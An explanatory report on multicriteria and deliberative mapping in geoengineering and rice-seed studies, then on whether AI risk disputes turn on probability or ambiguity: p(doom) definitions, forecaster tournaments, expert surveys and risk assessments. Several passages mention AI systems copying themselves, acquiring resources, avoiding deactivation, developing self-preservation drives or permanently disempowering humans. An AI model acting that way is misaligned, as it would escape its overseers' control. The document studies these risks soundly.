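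### Geoengineering

Bellamy and colleagues used multicriteria mapping on geoengineering, the deliberate, large-scale intervention in the Earth's climate. One controversial proposal, stratospheric aerosol injection, would cool the planet by spreading reflective sulphate particles high in the atmosphere. It had done better than other geoengineering proposals in several earlier appraisals.

The researchers briefly interviewed 24 people and chose 12 with varied jobs and opinions, including a volcanologist, a conservation charity manager, a civil servant and the manager of an engineering institution. Ten of the twelve had given at least one argument in favour of researching geoengineering, so the panel was not made up of opponents. All twelve judged seven core options as responses to climate change.

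| Core option | What it involves | Participants who ruled it out |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary low-carbon living | Encouraging homes and businesses to use less energy | 1 |
| Offshore wind | Getting more energy from turbines at sea | 0 |
| New market mechanism | Expanding trade in carbon permits | 1 |
| Biochar | Charring plant matter and adding it to soil | 0 |
| Air capture and storage | Removing carbon dioxide from the air | 0 |
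| Stratospheric aerosol injection | Reflecting sunlight with particles | 4 |
| Business as usual | Taking no further action | 5 |

The participants came up with 61 criteria and 23 principles between them, and seven participants added a total of nine options.

Participants' scores for how well aerosol injection would work depended on what they wanted it to do. Those who wanted lower temperatures scored it very highly, while those who wanted less greenhouse gas in the air scored it very poorly, because the particles would remove no carbon dioxide and the oceans would continue to acidify. This disagreement is a case of ambiguity, since both groups could accept the same predictions about temperature and carbon dioxide.

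The cost of the injections also depended on what people counted. The volcanologist called them "terrifyingly good value for money" and put the cost of delivering the particles at about a billion dollars. They looked much more expensive to participants who included compensation for regions whose weather got worse and the cost of having to continue, because if a government stopped suddenly, the warming the injections had been holding back would arrive quickly.

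Aerosol injection scored very poorly on environmental, political, social and ethical criteria. One participant could not imagine a satisfactory way to get the world's consent to it. Overall, it usually ranked below wind power and low-carbon living, and close to business as usual. Participants disagreed about whether aerosol injection or business as usual was worse. The volcanologist thought business as usual could never be the better option, the engineering manager thought the risks were about the same, and a climate scientist thought the particles would add to the risks.

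The engineering manager was the main exception to the general pattern, ranking geoengineering options above measures for cutting emissions. For many participants, the ranges also overlapped, so a lower-ranked option would beat a higher-ranked one if the first went well and the second went badly. Bellamy and colleagues point out that the GM crop study had similar overlaps.

Earlier appraisals mostly examined one geoengineering proposal alone or compared several with each other, using technical criteria such as effectiveness, feasibility and cost. Aerosol injection does well in such comparisons because it would act fast and the particles are cheap to deliver. Bellamy and colleagues attribute its poor performance in their study to the wider range of criteria and options.

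Adding new options can explain why aerosol injection ranked below wind power, which the earlier comparisons had left out. It explains much less well why biochar and air capture, at their best, often ranked above aerosol injection too. That result is probably due more to the social and environmental criteria, or to the choice of participants. Because the study changed the options, criteria and participants at once, its results can't show how much each mattered. Recalculating the twelve rankings with only the technical criteria would help separate their effects.

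### Adding citizens

Deliberative mapping extends the method to members of the public. Citizens and specialists judge the same options separately and meet partway through the process. The STEPS Centre's *Methods vignettes* explains that the method aims to reveal differences, but that any agreement remaining at the end should be more robust.

In *Deliberative Mapping of options for tackling climate change*, Bellamy, Chilvers and Vaughan (2014) describe doing this in 2012 with 13 residents of Norfolk, in eastern England, alongside the 12 specialists. They chose the residents from respondents to an online survey, aiming for a mix of ages, occupations and opinions about climate change. The survey did not reveal that the subject was geoengineering.

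The citizens spent a day discussing climate change, exploring the options and agreeing on criteria. The men and women worked in separate groups because earlier research had found differences in how they judge risk. Several weeks later they returned to question specialists for half a day, then spent the next half-day scoring and weighting the options. One of the 13 was ill and missed the scoring.

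The citizens produced 32 criteria, many of which resembled the specialists'. They treated safety as a subject in its own right, while the specialists had separate criteria for politics. The citizens raised naturalness unprompted when discussing geoengineering, but applied the idea inconsistently. Some of the women saw aerosol injection as artificial interference, while one called it natural because volcanoes do something similar.

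The citizens' rankings were close to those of most specialists. Low-carbon living and offshore wind came top in both, aerosol injection and business as usual did worst overall, and the other three options fell in between. The men preferred aerosol injection to air capture, while the women preferred the reverse. The women also ranked the carbon market much lower than the men did, partly because they feared wars over carbon permits. Bellamy and colleagues attribute this low ranking to a misunderstanding of the option, which is plausible and would mean that rankings can reflect confusion as well as values.

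The agreement between citizens and specialists is interesting but weaker than it looks. Both groups judged the same seven options, chosen and described by the same researchers. Only two of the 12 specialists came to the joint workshop, so most of the exchange that the method is meant to produce did not happen. The citizens said they wanted more time and information. Some of them became a little more favourable to geoengineering after hearing about real research, and a longer process might have moved them further in either direction.

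An earlier deliberative mapping project in the London borough of Camden looked at the shortage of kidneys for transplant. It had four citizens' panels, and the University of Sussex reports that some policies came out clearly ahead despite wide disagreement. In both projects, researchers set out to map differences and also found common ground.

### Rice seeds in India

More recently, Arora, Narayanarao and colleagues (2024), in *Agricultural innovations for sustainability*, used multicriteria mapping in Odisha, a state in eastern India. They asked 20 people to judge two ways of supplying farmers with rice seeds. In what they call the industrial way, laboratories breed high-yielding varieties. In the agroecological way, small farmers save, develop and share many local varieties. The participants were farmers, researchers, policymakers and extension workers, who advise farmers on new methods.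 They defined 68 criteria, which Arora and colleagues sorted into seven issues.

The farmers gave the industrial seeds the higher optimistic score for income, because a good harvest and a reliable market would bring in more money. They gave local seeds the higher pessimistic score, because farmers who have not paid for seed, fertiliser and pesticide lose less when a crop fails. Asking for a single middle score would have hidden this choice between a higher possible income and a smaller possible loss.

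Researchers, most of them agricultural scientists, also saw more economic potential in industrial seeds. The policymakers rated local seeds somewhat better on the economy, nutrition and resistance to stresses such as drought, even though official support goes mainly to industrial seeds. Every group that treated biodiversity as a main issue rated local seeds higher on it. Arora and colleagues admit this is unsurprising, because they had defined the agroecological approach partly by its diversity of seeds.

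The researchers also acknowledge that 20 interviews cannot support broad conclusions about policy. Even so, they recommend moving some subsidies away from industrial farming and giving more autonomy to Adivasi communities, the Indigenous peoples who grow many of the local varieties. There may be good reasons for both, but they rest mainly on the history of land seizures, which the article discusses at length, and on the researchers' values. A reader could accept every score in the study and still reject the recommendations.

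### Who takes part

Researchers choose participants for their variety, which supports some conclusions better than others. For *Unpacking sustainabilities in diverse transition contexts* (2017), Raven, Ghosh and colleagues held mapping workshops on solar power and urban transport in India and Thailand. Nine of the 17 participants in the Indian solar workshop were academics. Raven and colleagues argue that if their group was too narrow, a wider one would have shown even more diversity.

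That is a good defence of a finding that people disagree, because one informed dissenter is enough to establish it, but it does not defend a finding that people agree. The Norfolk citizens and most of the specialists ranked aerosol injection near the bottom, but people from a country already suffering dangerous heat might have ranked it higher. Bellamy and colleagues recommend repeating the exercise with citizens of other countries.

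More interviews help to some extent. A European project on obesity, which ran from 2003 to 2006, interviewed more than 180 people in nine countries about 12 policies. But even a larger group can't show what share of the population holds each view if researchers picked its members for variety. A minister who needs to know that should also commission a survey with a random sample.

### When one criterion makes up for another

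The specialists in the 2013 geoengineering study scored voluntary low-carbon living very poorly for effectiveness, because they doubted that many people would change their habits. It still ranked near the top for most of them, because they scored it highly for its environmental, social and ethical effects. A harmless option can therefore rank well even if it does little about climate change.

The 2014 article makes this harder to interpret. The citizens scored the same option very highly for effectiveness, and the article reports that the specialists agreed, which contradicts the earlier account. Readers who care mostly about cutting emissions should check the effectiveness scores before relying on the overall ranking.

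Participants could have prevented this with a principle that set a minimum level of effectiveness. Only the engineering manager ruled out low-carbon living, questioning its feasibility and thinking it no different from business as usual. The others may have been content with the trade-off or may not have noticed it. An interviewer could find out by pointing to the low score and asking whether the option's high rank still seemed right.

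### The organisers' own framing

Participants choose their own criteria, but the organisers still frame the exercise by setting the aim and the core options. In the geoengineering studies, the wind option meant producing more energy at sea, while the aerosol option meant focusing research and development on the particles. Under these definitions, participants were comparing electricity generation with a research programme. Most of their comments were about the effects of using the particles, so they seem to have assessed their use instead of the research.

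Bellamy and colleagues also left measures such as flood defences off the list because these deal with the local effects of climate change and do not reduce it. The distinction is reasonable, but a government with a limited budget may still have to choose between turbines and sea walls.

Letting people add options only partly solves this problem. In the 2013 study, five of the nine added options ranked above every other option their proposer scored. The core list may have missed some of the best ideas, or people may score their own ideas generously. The study's results can't show which, because each added option was scored only by its proposer. Organisers could test this by asking every participant to score the most popular additions in a second round. The manual also suggests that an oversight panel with varied views help choose the options at the start.

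Other methods can help with framing or replace multicriteria mapping. Q-method is better than mapping at finding groups of people who share an outlook, and it can help organisers choose core options, but it does not score those options against criteria. Scenario workshops let participants explore several possible futures, but are less suited to showing exactly which change in weights would reverse a ranking.

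### Whether it improves decisions

Most of the evidence for multicriteria mapping concerns participants' experience of it. All 12 specialists in the geoengineering study thought the method useful for mapping the issues. Three called the process logical or straightforward, and four found the resulting complexity difficult. A minister reading a summary may struggle more with that complexity than those four did after interviews of up to three hours.

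There is much less evidence about what happens afterwards. The University of Sussex reports that researchers presented the GM results to a senior minister, discussed the obesity results at major European policy events and involved the Department of Health in the kidney project. It does not identify any decision that changed as a result. Its staff developed the method and offer the software to subscribers, so they have good reason to mention such a decision if they know of one.

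Seeing the separate rankings might help a minister understand the objections to a choice without changing it, and a changed choice could be worse, so a change in the decision would not prove much by itself. Researchers could test for better understanding by giving one group of officials the separate rankings and another group only the average, then asking both to choose an option, say who would object to it and why, and name the evidence that would change their minds. If the officials with the separate rankings did no better, the extra interviews would be hard to justify.

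## Which AI risk questions turn on ambiguity and which on probability

Participants in the geoengineering study could agree on how much the particles would cool the planet and still disagree about whether the particles worked. People who argue about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) seem to have a different problem, because they often state their views as probabilities. Many of them have a "p(doom)", their estimate of the chance that AI leads to catastrophe. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) collects guesses ranging from 0 per cent (the AI researcher Yann LeCun) through about 50 per cent (Geoffrey Hinton and Paul Christiano) to almost 100 per cent (Eliezer Yudkowsky and Roman Yampolskiy).

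These experts may not all mean the same thing by doom, and two people with the same p(doom) can still want opposite policies. Their disagreement may therefore be about more than probability, unlike the toxicologists' argument about low-dose cancer. Other disputes about AI, such as whether a chatbot can be a friend, do not seem to be about probability at all.

### A test for ambiguity

Stirling says that ambiguity can persist after the outcomes have occurred, and that remark suggests a way to detect it. He did not devise the test below, which applies his definition of ambiguity to disputes about AI. It asks three questions:

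1. Would the parties still disagree if they could see everything that will happen under each option?
2. If the probabilities stay fixed, does the ranking of the options change when someone redefines the outcome, the baseline or the affected group?
3. Could both sides accept one criterion for settling a bet?

If a dispute is purely about probability, as the toxicologists' was, the answers are no, no and yes. For the farmer and the beekeeper, the first answer is yes.

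The words "under each option" separate disputes about cause from disputes about harm. Suppose office employment falls after companies adopt AI. Economists could know every job that disappeared and still argue about whether AI or high interest rates caused the losses. Seeing the same economy without AI would settle that argument, so it is a case of uncertainty. They could still disagree about whether the lost jobs were worth keeping.

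Nobody can look at such records, so people have to guess how they would react, and they may guess wrong. Someone might oppose a technology as dangerous, learn that it is safe, and find that they still object for another reason. The test also doesn't help with ignorance, because nobody can say how they would react to an outcome they have not imagined.

| Dispute | Would they still disagree after seeing everything? | Can redefinition change the ranking? | Could they agree on a bet? | Verdict |
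|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate on a fixed benchmark | No | No, under one scoring rule | Yes | Risk |
| Frequency of AI-assisted cyberattacks | Rarely | Sometimes | Yes, after agreeing what to count | Mostly uncertainty |
| When AI matches the best researchers | Rarely | Sometimes | Yes, with a good stand-in for the milestone | Mostly uncertainty |
| Human extinction | Rarely | Yes, if safety means delay | Yes | Uncertainty about the event, both about the response |
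| Loss of human control short of extinction | Often | Yes | Only on narrow signs of it | Both |
| AI companions | Often | Yes | On loneliness, but not on friendship | Both |
| Lost jobs | Sometimes | Yes | On numbers, but not on harm | Mostly uncertainty |
| Moral status of AI systems | Probably | Yes | No | Mostly ambiguity |
| Acceptable risk for earlier benefits | Not applicable, since a known outcome is no longer a risk | Yes | No | Ambiguity |

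### Benchmarks and cyberattacks

A benchmark is a set of test questions with an answer key. Testers can run the same AI model on the same questions repeatedly, so its error rate is a matter of risk in the strict sense, like the poisoning rate among trained users of the insecticide.

The benchmark's designers have already made the contestable choices, so little remains to argue about. Suppose two models each take a 100-question test. Model A gets 70 right and 10 wrong and declines to answer 20, while model B gets 80 right and 20 wrong. A doctor might prefer A because it makes fewer mistakes, while a quiz team might prefer B because it gives more correct answers. Once the designers decide whether a declined question counts as an error, everyone who follows their rule will rank the models the same way. But the benchmark may provide little evidence about whether the winner is safe to use in a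 hospital.

People who count AI-assisted cyberattacks have to make similar choices, such as whether to include a criminal who used a chatbot only to correct the spelling in a fraudulent email. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) cites a database of more than 1,000 incidents in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm. Leaving out the near misses would lower that number, even though the events would be the same.

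Once two analysts agree on what to count, they can forecast next year's total. Their evidence will be poor, because many victims never report an attack or never notice it, but this makes the forecast uncertain rather than ambiguous. How many attacks AI caused is also a factual question, though a harder one, because some of the criminals would have attacked anyway.

Ambiguity arises when a government has to choose which attacks to prevent. Suppose one measure would stop 900 frauds costing £1,000 each, and another would stop a single £5 million attack on a hospital. The second would prevent more than five times as much damage, but far fewer attacks.

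### When AI will match the best researchers

Forecasters of AI progress revise their estimates as evidence arrives, much as a Bayesian would expect. The AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group, estimates dates for several milestones, including the "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. Early in 2026, the group's Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for this milestone from late 2029 to mid 2028, according to the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

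A later milestone is the "Superhuman AI Researcher", which a company reaches when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish member of the group, had recently given even odds that this would happen before 2029. On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected it in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed development substantially.

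They changed their forecasts because METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. It would not have been surprised by any speed from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. Better measurements could narrow that range.

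Forecasters can also check their record. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared events with their group's published scenario and found that the quantitative measures had advanced at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. By July, with more data, their preliminary figure was about 75 per cent. Even this check involved some framing, because the 65 per cent figure was an average over categories of prediction. Across individual predictions, the mean was 75 per cent and the median was 84 per cent.

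The milestones are harder to observe than they sound. No company has to choose between its human researchers and its AI systems, so outsiders would have to guess which it would prefer. The group had tried to predict the Automated Coder milestone from the length of the programming tasks AI can complete. But Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, concede that nobody knows what length would correspond to the milestone, or whether any length would. Two people who want to bet should therefore pick something visible, such as the verdict of a panel they both trust, so that they disagree mainly about probability. They should also agree on what happens to the bet if governments slow development, since the November forecast does not cover that case.

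### What p(doom) measures

A p(doom) is much harder to interpret than a date. Suppose Anna thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that AI causes human extinction this century, and a 15 per cent chance that people survive but permanently lose control of their future. If doom means extinction, Anna's p(doom) is 2 per cent. If it includes permanent disempowerment, it is:

2% + 15% = 17%

Ben gives extinction 10 per cent and disempowerment 1 per cent, so his p(doom) is 10 per cent if "doom" means only extinction and 11 per cent if it also includes disempowerment. His p(doom) is higher than Anna's under the narrow definition and lower under the broad one, although neither has changed any belief.

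Some people also state their p(doom) on the assumption that someone builds very advanced AI. If Anna thinks there is a 50 per cent chance of that this century, and that neither disaster could happen without it, her p(doom) on this assumption is 0.17 ÷ 0.5, or 34 per cent. The same beliefs can therefore give a p(doom) of 2, 17 or 34 per cent.

Published definitions differ in this way. Grey and Segerie reserve the word "existential" for threats from which humanity could never recover its full potential, including extinction, permanent disempowerment by AI, and a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a study by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues that the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2024, used a narrower definition that covered extinction and a collapse in which, for at least a million years, the population stayed below 1 million or the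 world economy below $1 trillion a year. If AI systems seized power permanently but left billions of people alive in a booming economy, that would be an existential catastrophe under Grey and Segerie's definition but not under the study's.

The definition can also change which policy looks safer. Suppose a government could put AI systems in charge of defending the world against engineered viruses, with a 1 per cent chance of extinction and a 20 per cent chance of permanent disempowerment. If people stay in charge, the chances are 3 per cent and 5 per cent. Handing over control is safer if only extinction counts, but if both outcomes count equally, the total risk is 21 per cent with AI in charge and 8 per cent with people in charge. People who accept all four probabilities could therefore still disagree about which policy is safer.

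People may disagree about whether they have lost control to AI. Suppose that by 2100 governments follow AI advice on almost everything. Their citizens are healthy and rich, and every government has the legal right to ignore the advice, but none has done so for 30 years. One observer might see this as good administration and another as the end of self-government, and a complete history of the century would not settle their disagreement. They could still bet on narrower questions, such as whether a government that tried to switch off its AI adviser would succeed.

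### Sceptical and worried forecasters

In a tournament the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022, AI experts put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting events, put it at 0.38 per cent.

To find out why, Rosenberg and colleagues brought together 11 sceptics and 11 worried participants in April and May 2023. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The worried participants were all experts in the field, whom the researchers found through the study's funder, Open Philanthropy, and the effective altruism community, which has a strong interest in AI risk. For eight weeks, the two groups read, made forecasts and debated with one another. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried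 participant spent 31.

Neither group changed its estimate much. The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the worried group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so simple misunderstanding does not explain the gap.

The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best candidates was a finding by METR or a similar group that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation. For a typical pair of opponents, learning whether such a finding had been made would narrow the gap between their forecasts only from 22.7 to about 21.5 percentage points on average. So even if both sides agree on how to settle a bet, the result may not bring them much closer.

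One reason is that the participants disagreed about what the evidence would mean. The researchers asked how the risk would change if the world economy grew by more than 15 per cent in some year before 2070. Ten participants thought such growth would indicate higher risk, eight thought it would indicate lower risk, and four saw no effect. Some regarded it as evidence that people could control powerful AI, and others as evidence that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous. They were disagreeing about cause, and seeing the future under each option would settle the disagreement.

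The size of the disagreement also depended on how disaster was defined. When the researchers included less extreme disasters, such as the loss of half the world's population or a severe fall in well-being, the worried group's median probability of a disaster before 2100 was 35 per cent and the sceptics' was 7.6 per cent. Rosenberg and colleagues say that the disagreement shrank. The ratio between the medians did fall, from about 170 to 1 to less than 5 to 1, but the difference grew from about 20 percentage points to 27. Over the next thousand years, the medians were 40 and 30 per cent, so much of the dispute was about when a disaster would happen.

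The two groups' dates differed most on loss of control. Both groups thought it about 90 per cent likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant kinds of mental work. Yet the worried group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Three of the 11 sceptics answered "never". The sceptics expected that some important tasks would still need people and that AI's physical abilities would develop more slowly than its mental ones. These are factual disagreements, but some participants also said displacement would not necessarily be bad, which is a question of ambiguity.

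The study is better evidence of why informed people fail to persuade each other than of what AI experts believe. The researchers picked the 22 participants because they disagreed, so the sample doesn't represent AI experts in general. The forecasts also date from 2023, and AI has advanced a long way since then.

### Field's survey of AI experts

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of a broader group of experts. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at a leading AI conference, and received 111 responses. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16 per cent worked in industry and 9 per cent were AI safety researchers. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements on a scale from 1 to 5, but Field did not report a p(doom) for them.

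| Statement | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI | 51% |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% |
| Future AI systems will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% |
| People can always turn off AI systems that behave badly | 35% |

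Field found two clusters of opinion. Respondents in one saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to think that its risks were overstated and that people could turn off a badly behaved system. Respondents in the other saw AI as an uncontrollable agent that would try to preserve itself. Field concludes that some disagreements come from different ideas of what AI is.

Under the test, most of that seems to be uncertainty, though it sounds like ambiguity. If people could watch the next 50 years, they would see whether engineers managed to turn off the systems they wanted to turn off. Only a few cases would remain open to interpretation, such as whether a program has a "drive" of its own if it protects itself because its task requires it.

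Field also suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with AI safety research. Among respondents who knew at least a fair amount about scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI systems more capable than people, 15 per cent thought that people could always turn a bad system off, compared with 41 per cent of the others. But the link was weak for instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like resources and self-preservation. Familiarity with that idea had a correlation of −0.23 with the view that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in that view.

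In a small experiment within the survey, each respondent read one of four passages, chosen at random, three of which warned about AI or other technologies. None of the passages clearly changed people's opinions. If ignorance of the arguments were the main problem, the warnings might have had more effect, though a short passage can't convey much of a field, and only 87 people reached the last part of the survey. Worried people may also be more likely to study AI safety, and people interested in the subject were probably more likely to reply to Field's email.

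### Jobs and companions

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, studied arguments about AI in 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast. They used large language models to break the guests' arguments into premises and identify where the premises of optimistic and pessimistic arguments contradicted each other. The table gives the main kinds of underlying disagreement, excluding disputes over definitions.

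| Debate | Causes | Forecasts | Present facts | Values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | 40% | 26% | 19% | 11% |
| Jobs | 38% | 48% | 8% | 7% |
| Human relationships | 42% | 11% | 7% | 33% |

The debate about jobs was overwhelmingly about what will happen and why. Optimists mostly argued that earlier technologies had created new work to replace the old, and pessimists that AI breaks this pattern because it can do mental work. Economists can eventually use employment records to find out who was right, although they will have to separate the effect of AI from everything else that changes.

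The records would not settle every disagreement between two of the guests, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and the investor Ray Dalio. Both expected AI or automation to eliminate jobs. They disagreed about whether the gains would spread and whether displaced workers would recover without help, which are questions about cause and effect. But they also disagreed about whether a change that helps people on average is good enough if it badly harms some of them.

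The choice of measure can also reverse the conclusion. Suppose rapid adoption of AI removes 1 million office jobs that pay £40,000 a year and creates 1.2 million care jobs that pay £25,000. Compared with slower adoption that changes nothing, the country gains 200,000 jobs but loses £10 billion a year in wages, so a minister would favour rapid adoption if they counted jobs but not if they counted wages. Neither measure shows whether the former office workers got the care jobs. Grey and Segerie add a possible harm that employment figures would not show, the loss of purpose among people who are safe and comfortable but no longer better than machines at anything they value.

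Values mattered more in the debate about relationships. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the AI companion company Replika, argued that conversations with AI can reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman thought human contact was preferable. Koçak and colleagues read Huberman as questioning whether comfort from an artificial partner is the right benefit to measure, not as disputing Kuyda's results.

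Part of this debate is still about cause and effect. AI companions might give lonely people the confidence to make friends, or they might take up time those people would have spent making friends. Researchers could test this by giving companions to some volunteers and not to others, then counting how often each group saw friends a year later. If the users felt less lonely but saw their friends less, Kuyda and Huberman could agree on both results and still disagree about whether the users were better off.

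Many people who seem to be on opposite sides of this debate do not contradict each other. For example, someone can believe both that AI companions help isolated people and that human friends are better. One speaker could hold both views in about three-quarters of the pairs of conclusions on relationships, compared with 18 per cent of the pairs on extinction.

The relationships debate contained only 36 optimistic and 29 pessimistic conclusions, so the larger role of values and definitions there could be due to chance. Guests on one technology podcast may also share values that the wider public does not. And speakers left 42.5 per cent of their value premises unstated, so the language models had to infer them. The extinction result has some independent support from Rosenberg and colleagues' study, whose participants had eight weeks to bring out hidden differences in values and still disagreed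 mainly about what would happen.

### The moral status of AI systems

In Field's survey, 57 per cent of respondents agreed that some AI systems, now or in the future, may be moral patients, meaning beings whose welfare matters for its own sake, while 21 per cent disagreed and 22 per cent were neutral. Average agreement was 4.29 out of 5 among safety researchers, 3.29 among academics and 3.21 among people in industry, although Field describes support as similar across the groups. There were only about ten safety researchers, so their higher average may not be reliable. Respondents could also agree easily, because they had to accept only that some system "may" have this status at some time.

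Whether an AI system can feel anything is the factual part of the dispute. Even a complete record of the system's behavior and internal calculations might not answer this question, because scientists do not agree on what physical evidence would prove that something feels. This disagreement also makes it hard to agree on the terms of a bet.

Suppose everyone knew that an AI system felt no pleasure or pain but had lasting preferences, including a preference to keep running. Some people would say that frustrating those preferences harms it, and others that nothing without feelings can be harmed. Their disagreement would be a moral one, about who belongs to the affected group, and no further facts about the system could settle it.

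People's view of an entire future could depend on whether artificial minds matter morally. Grey and Segerie discuss the possibility that trillions of these minds will one day work in terrible conditions. If they matter, this could be the worst thing that has ever happened, but someone who counted only humans might see cheap labour and general prosperity.

### How much risk to accept for earlier benefits

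Before regulators can sort AI systems into risk categories, they have to decide who or what is at risk and how much risk is tolerable. Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, draws on work by the legal scholars Julia Black and Robert Baldwin to show that the acceptable level of risk is not a technical matter, although regulators often treat it as one. Fry also argues that some AI technologies present uncertainties that nobody can calculate, so calling these uncertainties "risks" is misleading.

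The disagreement would remain even if someone could calculate them. Suppose everyone accepted that developing AI quickly would save 10 million lives through earlier medicines, but carried an extra 1 per cent chance of a disaster that killed 800 million people. The expected number of deaths is:

0.01 × 800 million = 8 million

Someone who wants to minimise expected deaths would go ahead, for an expected net saving of 2 million lives, while someone who follows maximin would refuse. A third person might object that going ahead also endangers people other than the patients who gain, and that nobody has asked them. Seeing the future would not settle the disagreement, because even if the disaster happened and almost everyone regretted going ahead, that would not show whether a 1 per cent chance of it had been worth taking.

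In practice, people's answers also reflect their beliefs about the facts. Field asked when people should build AI that is better at scientific research than the best human scientists. Those who answered "soon" averaged 3.4 out of 5 on the statement that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI, and those who answered "never" averaged 1.8. Some might answer differently if they changed their minds about that statement. People who want the technology soon may also be more willing to believe that people can control it.

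### Extinction as the hardest case

Extinction seems to leave little room for ambiguity. Nearly everyone agrees that it would be terrible, and everyone could agree on whether it had happened. People could even bet on it, with the person who expects extinction taking money now and repaying a larger sum if humanity survives. Koçak and colleagues found that LeCun and Yampolskiy both treated extinction as unacceptable but disagreed about how fast AI would improve and whether people could recover from its failures. If they learned that a project would certainly kill everyone, both would presumably try to stop it.

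The case for ambiguity is that governments choose between policies that affect both the chance of extinction and how soon people receive the benefits of AI. Suppose a ten-year pause in development would halve the chance of extinction but delay medicines that would have saved 50 million lives. The table treats the final medians of the sceptical and worried forecasters as chances of extinction. It first counts only the 8 billion people alive today, then adds 100 billion people who might live later.

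| Chance of extinction without a pause | People who count | Expected lives saved by the pause | Lives lost to delay | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12% | 8 billion | 4.8 million | 50 million | Continue |
| 0.12% | 108 billion | 64.8 million | 50 million | Pause |
| 20% | 8 billion | 800 million | 50 million | Pause |
| 20% | 108 billion | 10.8 billion | 50 million | Pause |

If only living people count, the choice depends on the probability, so the worried group should pause and the sceptics should not. If future people count equally, both groups should pause, despite their enormous disagreement about the probability. Whether future people count equally is a moral question, and the answer changes only the sceptics' choice. Many philosophers deny that preventing someone's existence harms that person, and no forecast can show whether they are right.

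A defender of the probability view could reply that the worried group would still choose to pause if the delay caused ten times as many deaths. At 20 per cent, the danger is so large that most reasonable values lead to the same policy, and forecasting the danger correctly matters more than any philosophical argument. The reply is good, but it works only for people who already accept a high probability. It also assumes that a pause would reduce the danger. If less careful developers used the pause to take the lead, it could increase the risk, and the worried group would then have the strongest reason to oppose it.

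An adviser could give the minister the probability at which the two policies are equally good. If only living people count, the pause is better when the chance of extinction without it is above 1.25 per cent. If the future people count as well, the threshold falls to about 0.09 per cent. A minister who thinks the chance is between 2 and 20 per cent can choose the pause without settling the moral question, as long as the other assumptions hold. One who thinks it is between 0.1 and 1 per cent has to decide how much future people count.

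Some of the sceptical forecasters noticed that a lower probability need not change the policy. One told Rosenberg and colleagues that governments should respond to a 1 per cent chance of losing 60 per cent of humanity as they would to a 25 per cent chance, because both were far too high.

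## How current AI risk assessments present their conclusions

Ministers deciding how fast AI should develop see assessments in which someone has already chosen which harms to consider, questioned experts and combined their answers. They rarely see the individual forecasts.

Five kinds of assessment from 2025 and 2026 present their conclusions differently. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts about 24 risks. Other researchers build mathematical models of how AI could cause harm, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a meeting where 22 experts discussed the problems with these models. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes asking insurers for numerical estimates of invented catastrophes. The International AI Safety Report, led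 by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reviews published research for governments. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement of 30 November 2026, proposes limits on how capable AI may become.

The table places them on the grid of narrow or broad inputs and closed or open outputs.

| Assessment | What goes in | What comes out | Place on the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert survey | Ratings of 24 risks | A ranking with average probabilities | Fairly broad, mostly closed |
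| Risk models | Attack scenarios, test results, expert estimates | Expected damage, or the chance of crossing a limit | Narrow, and open only if rival models appear side by side |
| Dark speculation (a proposal) | Invented catastrophes | Summary figures for losses | Broad in scenarios, mostly closed |
| International AI Safety Report | Published research | Findings, gaps and disagreements | Broad, fairly open |
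| Capability limit (a proposal) | One measure of AI models | Above or below the limit | Narrow, closed |

### The survey of 272 experts

Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions anonymously over several rounds and can change their answers after seeing one another's ratings and reasons. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed them all. The experts came from 37 countries, but 79 per cent were from Europe or North America.

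The 24 risks ranged from toxic content to AI systems that pursue their own goals. For each risk they knew about, experts spread 100 percentage points across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was by September 2030. They did this for two scenarios, one in which organisations and governments added no new safeguards against AI risks and one in which they made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts".

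Without new safeguards, the experts' average estimate of the chance of catastrophe was at least 10 per cent for 18 of the 24 risks. With safeguards, it stayed above 10 per cent for five risks and above 5 per cent for all 24. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity without new safeguards.

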